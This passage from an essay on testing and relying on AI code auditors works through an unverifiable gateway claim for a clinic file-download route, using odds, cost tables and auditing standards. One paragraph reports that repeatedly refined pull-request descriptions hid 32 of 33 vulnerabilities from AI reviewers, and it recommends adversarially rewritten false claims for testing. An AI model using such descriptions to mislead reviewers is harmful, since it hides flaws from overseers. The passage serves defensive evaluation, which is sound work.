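Remedies work differently on different models, so an organisation should test its own auditor before relying on it. Past security fixes make good test cases because each provides a vulnerable version and a repaired one. For each fix, the team writes a true claim and a false one about the same operation. The false claims should include assurances about the vulnerable versions and alarms about the repaired ones. Comparing the verdicts gives Liu and Gao's assurance shift and alarm shift.

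The team also needs cases that Liu and Gao left out, in which the auditor can't settle the claim from the code. A claim such as "version 41 compares the caller's clinic with the file's owner on the download route" can appear in three versions of the same review:

| What the auditor receives | Correct verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| The running configuration, with that comparison | Supported |
| The running configuration, with only a login check | Contradicted |
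| No configuration | Undecidable |

An auditor that accepts the claim in the third version defers too much, while one that reports the check as missing makes the same mistake as the models in Muth and Margraf's study. The team should also calculate a trivial auditor's score, since a program that always answers "yes" would have beaten every model whose accuracy the study reported.

Before changing any instructions, the team should hold back some of the cases and not look at their results. It can try as many wordings as it likes on the rest, then freeze the best one and run it once on the held-back cases. If Liu and Gao had skipped this step, rewording would have gone into use with an apparent gain of 18 points.

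The test set must be fairly large, because only the cases where the verdict changes show whether a remedy helps. If ten verdicts change, at least nine must improve for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Liu and Gao saw 29 changes among 141 functions with false assurances, and at that rate a team would need about 50 such functions to see ten changes. The team should also repeat some runs, because a model's answers can vary even at its most predictable setting. It should run the whole test again when the provider updates the model.

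A team that accepts code changes from strangers should have someone repeatedly rewrite the false claims used to test its auditor, keeping the versions that get past it. Ordinary false claims won't show how the auditor copes with an attacker. In a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, cited by Liu and Gao, crude attempts to influence AI reviewers through pull-request descriptions could backfire by raising suspicion, but repeatedly refined descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems in actual use.

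### The procedure applied to the gateway

Step 1 splits the rewritten gateway claim into four claims: the gateway checks the login, it checks the clinic, it covers the new download route, and there is no way around it.

In step 2, a model reviews the change without the note. It finds that the handler returns any file whose identifier it receives, and flags the change as vulnerable.

In step 3, the checking model looks for lines in the repository that would settle each claim. It finds none, so it marks all four as unclear, but it can still look for indirect evidence. If the service's older handlers compare the caller's clinic with the file's owner, their programmers probably didn't expect the gateway to do so, although some teams deliberately check twice. If no handler makes the comparison, either the whole service depends on the gateway for it or every route is exposed, including the new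 one.

The final auditor then receives the code and the four claims, each marked unconfirmed. It concludes that the handler is safe only if something in front of it checks the clinic, and that the repository can't show whether anything does. The verdict has changed from "vulnerable" to "undecidable", and comparing the two reviews shows that the note caused the change.

The reviewer has no permission to test the gateway, so it asks the people who do. It requests the access rules that the software firm specified, and sends the hosting company this message:

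> Please send the records service's access rules from version 41, exported from the running gateway, and its network rules. Which rule compares the caller's clinic with the owner of the requested file, and will it apply to the new download route? Please also run the three attached requests on a test copy with invented patients, and send us the log entries from the gateway and the records service. Each request contains its own random code.

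The three requests are the ones described earlier. The code from the clinic's request for its own file should appear in both logs. The code from its request for another clinic's file should appear only in the gateway's log, marked as refused. If that code also appears in the service's log, the gateway let the request through.

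## Deciding how much a claim is worth and writing the finding

The hosting company may take days to answer the reviewer's message, and the developers want to know whether they can release the download endpoint. For now the reviewer has only the architecture note, which it can't confirm from the repository. It has to decide how far to believe the note, whether a person should spend time on the question, and what to write in its finding.

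### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Researchers who study auditors disagree about the right starting attitude. A neutral auditor neither believes nor disbelieves a company's management before seeing evidence. An auditor with presumptive doubt assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. US rules require neutrality. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), auditors must not assume that management is honest or dishonest, must not be satisfied with evidence that is less than persuasive, and must consider their own possible bias.

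Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, tested whether neutrality or presumptive doubt better predicts auditors' sceptical judgements. In an experiment with 96 auditors from one large firm in the Netherlands, they used one scale to measure neutrality and another to measure doubt, in the form of low trust in people. Low trust was the better predictor, particularly where the client's control environment was riskier. They conclude that presumptive doubt is appropriate, since auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is higher.

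That conclusion goes further than the result, because predicting who will be sceptical doesn't show that the sceptics were right. In *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, Nolder and Kadous (2018) cite Nelson (2009) and explain that researchers commonly measure scepticism by how high an auditor rates the risk and how much evidence the auditor demands. An auditor who rejected every claim would score very well on that measure, as would GPT-4.1, despite its many false alarms in Muth and Margraf's experiment.

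An AI auditor should take a team's past honesty into account when there is a checked record of it. If an organisation has checked 200 of the team's past claims and found three false, ignoring that record would waste good evidence. It makes sense to set aside a general impression of honesty, as the IAASB's changes to the international fraud standard suggest. The old standard told auditors to stay sceptical "notwithstanding" their experience of management's honesty. The IAASB removed those words because even mentioning past experience might weaken scepticism, and it wants auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

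Auditors also separate what they believe from what they rely on, and an AI auditor can do the same. PCAOB's *The Auditor's Responses to the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2010), now AS 2301, requires auditors to rate control risk at its maximum unless they have enough evidence for a lower rating. Control risk is the risk that a company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a serious error in time. The more auditors plan to rely on a control, the more persuasive their evidence must be. They can also choose not to rely on it and examine the accounts in other ways. An auditor can therefore be neutral about whether a manager is telling the truth and still plan the audit as if the control didn't exist. Similarly, the reviewer can decline to rely on the gateway note without suggesting that its writer was careless or dishonest.

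### Believing what people say

Philosophers have a similar dispute about testimony, or learning from what others tell us. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the two main positions. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back at least to Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to. Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, think the hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony.

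Both positions have problems. If trust is the default, a reader can reasonably believe an anonymous blogger just because nothing counts against the blog. Requiring independent reasons for belief makes it hard to explain how a three-year-old learns from her parents, or why a traveller can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid, in which the hearer needs only modest reasons but the speaker must actually be reliable.

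Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the default right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". One argument for that right is that hearers generally can't confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so without it they could learn almost nothing from others. Fricker replies that a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker and this statement, not proof that people in general tell the truth. The hearer can often get that evidence, for example from the speaker's record of true statements. She also separates the evidence a hearer already had for a claim from the evidence the speaker adds by making it. The calculation for the gateway note depends on the same separation.

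In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) disputes the idea that hearers must watch speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. He argues that social norms make true statements far more common than false ones, so people who simply believe what they hear will mostly be right. He also uses studies of lie detection to argue that watching speakers is reliable only in conditions where blind trust would be reliable too. On his view, anyone who wants hearers to watch speakers needs a reason other than reliability.

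Herbert's argument is more convincing for conversation than for safeguard claims. Honest people are often wrong about systems they haven't looked at recently, as GitLab's engineers were about their backups. A reviewer with the gateway's configuration can also check the claim against its rules, which are much better evidence than a speaker's tone of voice.

Trusting a claim by default works best when the writer was in a position to know, false claims are rare and a mistake is easy to reverse. It works badly when the writer gains from being believed, when a stranger could have written the claim, or when a mistake would harm people who had no say. The gateway note is somewhere in between. A colleague probably wrote it in good faith, but nobody knows whether they had looked at the gateway's rules, and a mistake would harm patients.

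### What the note is worth

The reviewer can use odds to work out how far the note should move their estimate. The inputs here are assumptions chosen to show the method.

Before reading the note, the reviewer gives a probability of 0.70 that the gateway does everything in the rewritten claim. The probability is no higher, even though this type of safeguard is common, because all four parts of the claim must be true. A reviewer who was 91% sure of each part, and treated them as independent, would be about 69% sure of the whole.

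The reviewer also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the note is if the safeguard exists than if it doesn't. Assume that documents assert the safeguard in 95% of cases where it exists and in 60% of cases where it doesn't, perhaps because someone planned it and never built it, or because the gateway checks only logins. Then:

- odds before the note: 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33
- likelihood ratio: 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.58
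- odds after the note: 2.33 × 1.58 ≈ 3.69, or a probability of 0.79

The same result is easier to see in whole numbers. Of 1,000 services like this one, 700 have the safeguard, and 665 of those have a note. The other 300 lack the safeguard, but 180 of those have a note anyway. So 665 of the 845 services with a note have the safeguard, or 79%.

The note adds only nine percentage points because it would probably be there whether or not the safeguard exists. If only 5% of services without the safeguard had such a note, reading one would raise the probability to 98%. The reviewer's estimate therefore depends heavily on how often this organisation's documents describe things that don't exist, which most organisations have never counted.

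On the same assumptions, finding no note would be more informative than finding one. Of the 155 services without a note, only 35 have the safeguard, so the probability that the safeguard exists would fall to 0.23. This wouldn't hold for a small team that rarely writes anything down.

A reviewer that counts copies of the note as corroboration can overestimate the probability. If it treated the note and three copies as independent, it would multiply the odds by 1.58 four times and reach a probability of 0.94. Each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 0.79. An engineer who tested the gateway before writing about it would add new evidence.

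The developers might add that no clinic has ever reported seeing another clinic's files. Under the PCAOB's 2010 text, auditors can't infer that a control works just because they found no errors, and must test the control directly. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence here, because nobody has used the new route.

### What a check adds

Checking the claim against the repository doesn't change the probability that the safeguard exists, because the answer would be "unclear" either way. A check becomes useful when the hosting company sends the configuration and a model can compare the claim with it.

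The table uses deepseek-chat's results on Liu and Gao's separate checking task, which included 203 true and 251 false statements that a guard existed. The last column applies those rates to the gateway claim, starting from 0.79.

| Checker's answer | When the claim is true | When the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the safeguard exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.97 |
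| Unclear | 8% | 14% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Refuted | 2% | 76% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

These rates come from one model and from C and C++ functions of at most 150 lines. Liu and Gao also warn that real errors may be harder to refute than the false statements they wrote. A gateway configuration with inherited rules and exceptions could well be harder to check. If the checker confirmed 30% of false claims instead of 10%, a "confirmed" answer would raise the probability to only 0.92.

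The "refuted" row is based on only about four statements (2% of 203). The 95% confidence interval for that 2% runs from 1% to 6%, and at 6% a refuted claim would still have a 23% chance of being true. The reviewer should therefore show the gateway team the rule that seems to refute the claim before reporting a vulnerability.

A "refuted" answer is much weaker evidence when the claim is that a safeguard is missing, because deepseek-chat also rejects many such claims that are true. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, a rejection lowers that only to 36%, while a confirmation raises it to 84%.

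The rates also support part of Herbert's argument. A reviewer that accepted confirmed claims and rejected all others would be right 90% of the time, however common true claims were. A reviewer that accepted every note would be right only 79% of the time here, but in an organisation whose notes were 95% accurate, it would be right more often than one that checked. Checking is still worthwhile because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

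### Comparing the costs

Suppose that relying on an absent safeguard means staff must spend 200 hours investigating the breach, informing the clinics and repairing the system. A model's check takes one hour, including setup. If the check doesn't confirm the claim, a person spends five hours following up and always finds the right answer.

Relying on the note loses no time if the safeguard exists. There is a 21.3% chance that it doesn't, in which case 200 hours are lost, so the expected loss is 0.213 × 200, or about 43 hours.

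Checking the claim first takes one hour. There is a 27% chance that the check won't confirm the claim, which adds an average of 1.4 hours of follow-up. There is also a 2.1% chance that the safeguard is absent but the checker confirms it anyway, which adds an average of 4.3 hours. The expected total is about 7 hours, roughly a sixth of the total for relying on the note.

Sending the question straight to a person takes even less time, at 5 hours. This would be true even if the model's check took no time, because a "confirmed" answer still leaves a 3% chance that the safeguard is absent. The expected loss from these false confirmations is 3% of 200 hours, or 6 hours, which is more than the person would need. But if a second model could catch half of them without adding time, checking first would take about 4.5 hours and become the fastest option.

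The best choice changes with the size of the loss:

| Loss if an absent safeguard is relied on | Rely on the note | Check first | Ask a person at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 50 hours | 10.7 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 200 hours | 42.6 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 1,000 hours | 213 | 23.7 | 5 |

Relying on the claim loses the least time if the loss is below about 12 hours, and checking first loses the least from there up to about 124 hours. Above that, a person should look immediately.

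The choice also depends on how likely the safeguard is to be absent. With a loss of 200 hours, relying on the claim makes sense only if that probability is below about 0.9%. Checking first has the lowest expected loss between 0.9% and about 15%. If the reviewer had started from 0.80 instead of 0.70, checking first would have been slightly better than asking a person. The case against relying on the note alone is strong, but the choice between a model and a person is close.

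This calculation counts staff hours but not harm to patients, which is a reason to involve a person sooner. It also leaves out how waiting for the feature would affect clinics, and the limits on people's time. An organisation with 100 such claims a week would need 500 staff hours if it sent them all to people, but about 135 hours of follow-up if it checked them first. With only a few engineers, it might reasonably check first and have people re-examine the confirmed claims that would do the most damage if false.

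An organisation can replace the assumed numbers with its own by recording how each claim turns out. It should also check a random few of the claims it would otherwise accept without checking. The PCAOB's 2010 text requires some unpredictability in what auditors test, for example by including items they would otherwise skip as too small. Random checks would show how often accepted claims are false and prevent people from learning which claims are never checked.

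### The cost of too much doubt

If a reviewer treated every unproven safeguard as missing, people would soon stop reading its findings, even though it would avoid relying on absent safeguards. Some models already come close to doing this. When Liu and Gao gave models no notes, deepseek-flash with reasoning off found 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the functions that a programmer had already fixed. Even with true notes, qwen-plus cleared 31% of the fixed functions and kimi-k2.6 cleared 22%. Turning reasoning on mostly made deepseek-flash flag more functions, without making it much better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones.

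False alarms would be an even bigger problem in ordinary work, where most code has no serious fault. Deepseek-flash flagged about 60% of the fixed functions. If one function in 100 were vulnerable, a model with those rates would raise about 76 false alarms for each real fault it found. The real number is probably lower, because a fixed function closely resembles the vulnerable version, which makes it harder to clear than typical code, and some of the fixed functions may contain other faults. But even ten false alarms for each real fault would give a team good reason to switch the reviewer off.

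Reviewers can prevent some false alarms by presuming the standard protections of a framework, the ready-made code on which developers build an application. For example, the page templates in Django, a framework for websites written in Python, convert special characters in a user's text by default, so that a browser displays the text instead of running it as code. The reviewer can check in the repository that the installed version has this protection on by default, that the page uses Django's templates, and that nobody has turned the conversion off for this piece of text. After that, the reviewer can probably rely on the protection, because many other teams use and test the same code. Demanding further proof for every page would waste time.

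A reviewer shouldn't assume a protection exists if it depends on facts only the application's developers know. A framework can check that someone has logged in, but it can't determine which clinic owns a file unless the developers have supplied that information. Most gateway products can also restrict access by clinic, but their manuals show what a customer could set up and aren't evidence of what version 41 does.

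### Wording the finding

The reviewer can use the probability of 0.79 to decide who should look at the claim next, but it shouldn't put that number in the finding, where readers might take it for a measurement. The verdict describes what the evidence establishes, so a claim with a probability of 0.97 is still undecidable if, for example, nobody has seen the network rules.

The finding should give the severity of the problem both with and without the safeguard, so that readers can see how much depends on the claim. If both severities are low, nobody needs to verify the claim. Financial auditors similarly assess inherent risk separately from control risk. A standard published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010) defines inherent risk as how prone an item is to serious error before considering any controls. For a code reviewer, the equivalent is how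 bad the fault would be if the claimed safeguard were absent.

If the hosting company's reply backs the claim, the reviewer could write:

> The claim is supported for design and implementation, but we can't assess operation yet because the download route has had no traffic. The hosting company exported version 41 from the running gateway. This version refuses requests for another clinic's files, and the rule will cover the download route from its release. The network rules don't let traffic bypass the gateway. The hosting company ran our three test requests on a test copy, and the log entries match the codes we supplied. Severity is low with the gateway rule but would be high without it, because the handler has no check of its own.

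This wording tells readers who produced the evidence, and warns a future engineer not to remove the rule. If the configuration contains only a login check, the finding would be:

> Version 41 contradicts the claim. It requires a valid login but does not compare the caller's clinic with the file's owner, and no other rule covers this route, so a user at one clinic could download another clinic's files. The severity is high now and will be low once the comparison is in place. The route should not be released until the gateway or the handler makes this comparison and the second test request fails.

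The reviewer should attach the rules it read so the gateway team can point out anything it missed. It doesn't need to speculate about why the note was wrong.

A finding is easiest to write badly when the reviewer can't settle the claim behind it. "Missing permission check" would be a false alarm if the gateway works, and "possible permission issue, please verify" doesn't tell the developers what to verify or whom to ask. Passing the change without a comment is worse than either. When financial auditors can't get enough evidence for an opinion, the PCAOB requires them to state that they aren't giving one or to withdraw from the audit. An AI reviewer should likewise say when it couldn't settle a claim.

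### The finding on the download endpoint

The hosting company hasn't replied yet, so the reviewer reports:

> This finding is undecidable. The download handler returns any file whose identifier it receives, without checking who owns the file. According to the architecture note, the API gateway verifies the user and the clinic first, but nothing in the repository confirms or refutes this. The severity is low with the gateway check and high without it, because a user at one clinic could then download other clinics' patient files, as could a stranger if the gateway doesn't check logins either. We need the hosting company to provide the records service's access rules from version 41, exported from the running gateway, along with the gateway's network rules and the log entries for the three test requests. We also need the software firm to provide the access rules it specified. The route should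 not be released until this evidence supports the claim, or until the handler itself compares the caller's clinic with the file's owner.

The advice not to release the route is based on severity. A claim that can't be decided doesn't have to block a change on its own. If the endpoint served only the clinics' opening hours, the reviewer could give the same verdict on the gateway and still let the change through.

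Adding the comparison to the handler may be the quickest fix, because the developers can do it without waiting for another company. But the handler would need a reliable way to identify the calling clinic. If it relied on a clinic name in the request, anyone who bypassed the gateway could enter a different one. The handler should instead verify a signed login token itself. The second and third test requests should then fail even when sent directly to the handler on a test copy.

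If the hosting company refuses to send anything and the developers don't change the handler, the auditor still can't tell whether the claim is true. Someone at the software firm who has authority over patient data would then have to decide whether to release the route anyway, and should record that decision under their own name.
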